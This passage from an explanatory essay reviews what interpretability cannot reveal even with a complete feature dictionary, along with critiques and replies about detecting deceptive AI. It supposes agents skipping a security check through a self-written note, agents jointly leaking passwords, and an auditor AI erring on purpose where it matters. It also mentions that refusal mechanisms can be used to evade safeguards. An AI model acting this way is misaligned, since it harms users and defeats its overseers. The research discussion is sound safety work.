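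Hewitt's experiments refute the strong claim that directions always behave linearly but, as he acknowledges, are consistent with the weaker claim that only some features do. Many experiments need only the weaker claim, because researchers can test whether a particular feature behaves linearly over the range of strengths they plan to use. But the weaker claim doesn't justify a developer in assuming that an untested feature or combination of features will behave as its label suggests.

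### Which side effects could a better dictionary remove?

Some side effects arise because a direction in the dictionary mixes several concepts. If the "Gender bias awareness" direction also includes a general concept of discrimination, a better dictionary could separate the two, and editing the gender feature might then leave age bias unchanged. Anthropic and O'Brien et al. both suggest that larger dictionaries might allow more precise edits, but neither tested this. Size alone is unlikely to be enough, since Anthropic found off-target effects with a dictionary of 34 million features.

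The model's real features would still overlap even with a perfect dictionary, as they do in the pentagon. Someone could raise A's reading without changing B's by choosing an edit at right angles to B. But for each increase of 1 in A's reading, this edit also raises the reading of E, A's other neighbour, by 0.62, twice as much as before.

A larger model has more room for such adjustments. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, an edit can leave up to 4,095 independent directions unchanged. That would be enough to protect the features a developer cares about most, but not to protect millions of features at once.

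A cleaner feature would not remove associations that the model has learned. If later layers infer a person's views on immigration from their views on abortion, a cleaner abortion feature would still trigger that inference. Preventing it would require finding the later features involved and holding them fixed. Anthropic therefore suggests studying how features work together in circuits.

The damage from rescaling and the concentration of probability depends mainly on the strength of the edit. A better dictionary would help only if its features worked at lower strengths. Developers could also edit less often. O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering refusal only when a separate classifier considers a request suspicious or is unsure about it. Anthropic suggests multiplying a feature's existing activation, which would change nothing where the feature is inactive. Both methods would leave many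 ordinary requests unaffected, but the edit could still do as much damage wherever it applied.

Researchers can tell these causes apart by comparing activations immediately after an edit with those in later layers. Overlap shifts another feature's linear reading in proportion to the size of the edit, and an edit of fixed size produces the same shift on every prompt. Effects that vary with the prompt, or change direction as the edit gets stronger, come from later processing. Researchers could also test random directions of the same length in Phi-3 Mini. If these reduced its mathematics score as much as editing the refusal feature did, the size of the edit would be a more likely cause than anything specific to refusal.

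## What would stay out of reach if every feature were known?

Suppose researchers had a complete dictionary of a language model's features, with a correct description of each. Auditors would no longer miss a feature because it was rare or because another feature had absorbed it, and labels would no longer mislead them. But the dictionary would only list what the model can represent. What the model does also depends on how features combine, on the input, and often on software outside the network. Some of the remaining limits come from the amount of analysis required, and better tools might overcome them. Others would remain however good the tools became, because they involve information that the model doesn't contain.

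### Combinations of features

The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million features, so the number of possible pairs is

34,000,000 × 33,999,999 / 2 ≈ 580 trillion

A computer checking a million pairs of features per second would need about 18 years to check every pair. At the same rate, checking every group of three would take more than 200 million years.

Explaining a single answer doesn't require checking most of these pairs, because fewer than 300 features are active on an average token, which makes at most about 45,000 pairs. Ruling out a behaviour on every input is much harder, because it has to cover features that are active together only in prompts nobody has written yet.

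People can also know every part of a network and still disagree about what the parts do together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of studies of small networks that learned group operations, such as working out which single shuffle has the same effect as two shuffles in a row. Chughtai and colleagues proposed an explanation of how these networks did this in 2023. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered another, and in 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete. These networks were tiny compared with a language model, and researchers could inspect every weight.

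Only software could examine combinations of features on the scale of a language model. AI agents can already choose and run interpretability tools. If a model hides a gender bias, for example, an agent could test whether the activations contain information about gender, build a steering vector from that information, and check whether the model uses that direction. Barez and colleagues report mixed progress, however. Karvonen and colleagues found in 2026 that agents with tools such as activation oracles had no clear advantage over agents that could only question the model. Natural language autoencoders did help agents find the objective of Anthropic's hidden-objective model, so the benefit depends on the tool and the problem.

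### What a clean test record can prove

If people can't check every combination, they have to rely partly on tests. Suppose a model deceives its users on a fraction p of inputs. The probability that n independent tests all fail to catch it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model deceives at a small rate p, the chance of seeing no deception in n independent tests falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Testers who see none can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/n.

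| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in a billion requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 1 billion | 3 in 1 billion | 3 |

Even these limits apply only to inputs like those in the tests, so they don't cover an attacker who searches for the one prompt that works. The tests also have to be independent, because a thousand versions of the same scenario provide much less evidence than a thousand separate scenarios.

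The same arithmetic applies to an AI system that does the auditing. Suppose it judges whether each of 34 million features could contribute to deception, and people check 300 of its judgments at random without finding a mistake. Its error rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean 340,000 wrong judgments. An untrustworthy auditor might make very few mistakes, but on the features that mattered most, and a random sample would probably miss them.

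A complete dictionary would make testing more efficient, because researchers could activate a suspicious feature directly, as they do in stress tests, without first finding a prompt that activates it. Amodei hopes for more, suggesting that looking inside models might let developers "systematically block all jailbreaks", meaning all the prompts that get past a model's safeguards. A claim about all prompts would require a proof, because no number of tests can support it.

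A proof about a network's behaviour is possible in principle, because a network is a finite mathematical object. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, consider formal verification of large models a distant prospect, partly because the environments in which models act are hard to formalise. For example, the same program can be a security test or an attack, depending on who runs it and whether they have permission. A proof would cover only the property that someone had specified formally.

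Small effects are another obstacle. Suppose an explanation leaves out a million weak connections, each of which can move a token's score by 0.00001. If their effects are random, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.01. But if an input makes them all push the same way, the total is 10, which could easily change the answer. Even high average accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that an explanation is accurate in the worst case.

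*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to limit how much the details left out of an explanation could matter. It borrows renormalisation from physics. To describe a magnet, physicists can group its atoms into blocks, replace each block with a summary, and repeat. At larger scales, they can safely ignore details whose influence shrinks with each step. Greenspan and colleagues hope to describe a network's features at different levels of detail in the same way. So far this is a research proposal, and they allow that it might yield only "diagnostics" instead of guarantees. They also acknowledge that nobody knows the natural scale for a language model, whereas physicists can use distance or energy.

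### Concepts without words

A correct description of a feature can still be too hard for people to follow. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) describes human and machine concepts as two overlapping sets. For a concept that only machines have, the best description might be several pages long, or just a collection of examples. The paper also predicts that many concepts that seem shared would differ on careful inspection. For instance, a model might represent leaving out an inconvenient fact as a kind of politeness rather than deception. An auditor who looked up "deception" in the feature dictionary would then miss a case that most people would want to include.

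The paper proposes inventing words for such concepts. People could combine a new word with ordinary language to discuss the concept and to instruct the model. Sharkey and colleagues cite some evidence that people can learn concepts from machines. Researchers extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game, and taught them to grandmasters.

Chess is a favourable case, because grandmasters can check whether a new idea helps them find better moves. Some scientific models are favourable cases too. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* reports that the activations of Evo 2, a model of DNA, reveal where a species belongs on the tree of life. Biologists already knew the tree, so Goodfire could tell that the pattern was real. An auditor trying to understand an unfamiliar feature that affects how a model treats its users would have no known answer to check against.

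Nobody has shown that any feature is impossible for people to learn, so the limit on human understanding may be practical rather than fundamental. Even if people could learn any one concept, they could not learn millions of them, and would still depend on AI systems to pick out the ones that matter.

### Plans spread over many steps

Language models increasingly work as agents, which carry out a task over many steps. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) calls the software that turns a model into an agent a "harness". The harness runs tools, stores and retrieves notes, and sometimes coordinates several agents. It may also summarise or discard earlier text between steps. Part of what determines an agent's next action is therefore in files and messages outside the network, which a dictionary of the model's features doesn't cover.

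Knowing every feature might not reveal harm that develops over many steps or across several agents. Suppose an agent writes itself a note to skip a slow security check. A hundred steps later, when its input no longer includes the reason for the note, it reads the note and skips the check. The features active then may represent nothing worse than following an instruction. Similarly, one agent might collect passwords for a backup while another copies the backup to a server that its instructions describe as safe. Each agent's features could look harmless even though the two agents together had leaked the passwords.

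*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) argues that explaining why an agent chose one action doesn't explain why the whole run failed. But an agent's notes and messages are easier to read than its activations. With a complete record of the run and a complete dictionary of features, investigators could follow a plan from the model to a file and back again. The problem is therefore mostly practical, though a study of web agents suggests it will be difficult to solve.

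In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tasks on live websites, along with a list of the actions available on each page. About a third of the model's 2,071 actions were not on the list. For example, when the model had to find a particular car for sale, it tried to type into a search box that was not among its options.

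A linear probe could partly predict these invented actions before the model had written anything. Given one invented and one valid action, it would rate the invented one as more likely to be invented 80% of the time. Steering along the probe's direction corrected 85% of the invented actions but disrupted 7% of the valid ones. If those rates held for all actions, the share of bad actions would fall from about 33% to 10%.

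Aghzal and colleagues had much less success explaining the failures. Changing the attention heads and MLP layers that seemed responsible fixed at most 8.9% of the failures, and existing autoencoders had no interpretable features that accounted for the decisions. A small change in how the prompt listed the actions removed much of the steering effect.

A complete dictionary would solve the problem of missing features, but researchers would still need to find out what caused a decision, usually by comparing two runs that differ in only one respect. When Aghzal and colleagues removed an agent's chosen action from its list, the agent invented an action only 38% of the time, and the two runs then visited different pages and were no longer comparable. The source of the decision also varied. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same page element before and could recover it from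 its own history even when the researchers corrupted the list. The model is small and dated, so its error rates are weak evidence about current agents, but more capable agents take longer and more varied routes, which would make matched comparisons even harder.

### Choosing what to steer towards

A complete dictionary of features would give developers millions of controls, but they would still have to decide how to set them. When O'Brien and colleagues strengthened Phi-3 Mini's refusal feature, the higher of their two settings blocked a few more unsafe requests than the lower one but many more safe ones. Someone who cared only about preventing harm might prefer the higher setting, while someone running a medical advice line might reject both, and nothing in the network could settle their disagreement.

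Strengthening a feature for openness might make a model more honest with its users, but it might also lead the model to reveal a confidential document or another person's medical history. Barez and colleagues point out that understanding how a model refuses requests doesn't establish what it should value. Developers currently try to specify this in other ways, such as by training models on people's ratings of answers or on written principles.

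Knowing the features could still improve the decision. Developers could see which values conflict in a particular case and check whether a model that appears to follow a principle actually uses it. But people would have to choose the principle, so even complete knowledge of the features would not remove this limit.

### Abilities the model lacks

Editing a feature changes what later layers receive, but the weights still determine what those layers can compute. If a model has never learned to read a language, strengthening a feature for that language won't supply its grammar and vocabulary. In theory, someone could force the right translation by choosing a different edit at every token, but they would need to know the translation already.

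Simple edits can work poorly even when a model has the relevant knowledge. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared steering vectors with prompts for several kinds of behaviour. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8, slightly above the 87.9 for prompting with Llama 3.1 8B. For imitating public figures, steering scored only 51.4, while prompting scored 89.1. Since prompting worked well, the low steering score probably reflects how little a single direction can convey rather than a lack of knowledge. A complete dictionary of features might narrow that gap by letting developers activate many relevant features together.

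People can add something new to a model by changing its weights. Barez and colleagues describe a method called ROME, which finds the layer most responsible for a fact and slightly changes its weights so that the model gives a different answer. Early methods of this kind damaged models' general abilities, and newer ones do so much less. Such edits can teach a model that a company has a new chief executive, but developers still need training to teach it a new skill, such as practising law.

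Feature editing is more useful for abilities that a model has but doesn't show. Suppressing the features that make a model refuse can reveal what it can do, which is valuable for safety testing but dangerous if done by someone who wants to misuse the model.

### Who can use the dictionary

People need access to a model's activations to read or edit its features. Sharkey and colleagues note that developers have this access to their own models, while users may not. A company could have a complete dictionary of its model's features, and its customers would still see only text. They would have to rely on the company to tell them what the features showed and whether the model answering them was the one it had examined.

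Outside auditors would still need access to the model. A developer could grant it or a law could require it, but progress in interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient to provide it.

Publishing the weights gives everyone access, including people who want to cause harm. Barez and colleagues warn that attackers could use a published account of how a model refuses requests to write prompts that avoid triggering the refusal. Editing methods that correct a model's factual errors can also introduce them. Barez and colleagues still defend open research because it lets outsiders repeat experiments and find failures that a developer has missed. They recommend that researchers tell developers about a serious weakness before publishing the details.

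### The case against relying on interpretability

In May 2025, two critiques questioned how much safety researchers should expect from interpretability. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) objects to a common argument he once believed. The argument is that only interpretability can reliably expose a deceptive AI, because such an AI could easily fake its behaviour but would find it much harder to fake its internal processes. Nanda thinks this applies a double standard, because people notice the flaws in behavioural tests but overlook equally serious flaws in tools that read a model's internals.

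He doesn't expect either approach to provide highly reliable protection against AI far more capable than people. He suggests a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough definition of "highly reliable". A complete dictionary would fix some of the problems he cites, such as tools that miss or misdescribe features, but others would remain. Models seem to contain a "long tail" of special cases and half-learned rules alongside their cleaner structure, and it is hard to prove that none of these produces deception. Training a model against a readout can also make the readout less reliable.

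One commenter on Nanda's post suggested that if people understood 99.9% of a model, they could deal with the long tail by running only that part and leaving out the rest, along with any deception it might contain. Nanda accepted that this might work with a strict enough definition of understanding, but he worried about "what may emerge from combining many things that individually make sense" and doubted that anyone could reach 99.9%.

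Nanda guesses that important abilities, including deception, belong to the cleaner part of a model, which would make them easier to find. He is unsure how far his pessimism applies if large numbers of AI systems take over the research. In an interview with Robert Wiblin later that year, he gave up on the most ambitious version of the goal and said he saw no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

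Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) go further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argue that language models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, whose overall behaviour comes from huge numbers of weak interactions. Meteorologists don't predict a storm by following each molecule, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron. Most people can't fully explain why they chose one parking space over the one next to it.

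Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that an explanation short enough to keep in mind must leave out some of what a leading model does. The model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation might take up a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. If the explanation captured everything the model did, nobody would have needed such a large model. It will tend to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

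This is a strong argument against a short explanation of a whole model, but it doesn't rule out a complete dictionary of features, which would be long. People could look up the parts they need, as engineers do when they maintain software too large for one person to hold in mind. The argument matters more for claims about everything a model might do, because people would have to compress the whole dictionary into a single conclusion or trust a computer to do it for them.

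Hendrycks and Hiscott's article in AI Frontiers also criticises the field's record. In 2021, researchers found that the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in the language model BERT shared a clear theme, but the theme disappeared when they used different text. In 2023, Google DeepMind spent months studying how its Chinchilla model did one task, and the parts it identified worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. They conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent".

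That judgment was harsh in 2025 and is harder to defend now that interpretability tools have helped explain several incidents involving commercial models. But some of the most useful tools fit their recommendation to start with patterns across many neurons. The approach they favour, representation engineering, finds such patterns and uses them to change a model's behaviour. Hendrycks helped develop it, so he has a stake in the comparison. The limits above also apply to it, since developers would still have to decide what to change and could test only some inputs.

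### Replies to the critics

Goodfire accepts that models are complex systems but argues that they can still be understood. Biologists have learned a great deal about living things by studying them at several levels despite imperfect measurements, whereas researchers can record every activation in a network and repeat an experiment as often as they like. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* similarly compares doing without theories of how models work to epidemiologists doing without genetics, and argues that deep causal theories always lead to new techniques eventually. "Always" is too strong, and a theory that arrives after the systems it was meant to make safe would be of little help. Still, the comparison with biology is a good answer to the claim that complexity alone makes a system impossible to understand.

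Goodfire's other main argument is that the field is young. It estimated in 2025 that fewer than 150 people worked on interpretability full time. *Reverse engineering*, a page in a review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on uncovering models' internal algorithms. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite more than a decade of disappointing results, but much of that work concerned image classifiers or explained which parts of an input mattered, so it is only a rough guide to newer methods. Goodfire has a commercial reason to be optimistic, although it says that "success is not guaranteed".

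More researchers, and AI systems that automate much of the research, could substantially ease the practical limits. They might find ways to summarise combinations of features or to follow a model's plan through a long run. Their results would still need checking, and adding researchers or automation cannot settle what a model ought to value.

Interpretability can be useful without being complete, and Nanda recommends it as one of several layers of defence. Suppose behavioural tests miss 10% of dangerous models and a probe misses 30%. Together they miss only 3% if they fail independently, but still 10% if the probe fails on every model that the tests miss. A mediocre tool can therefore be worth having if it catches some of the models that the others miss. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which are simple and need little enough compute to run all the time.

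Layers of defence can also create false confidence. A developer who finds no deception feature might relax other safeguards, and would then be less safe than one who had never looked. Barez and colleagues therefore want auditors to state how much of a model they examined and with which tools. For example, an auditor would report finding no deception circuit among the highest-scoring 10% of connections, rather than claim that the model has none.
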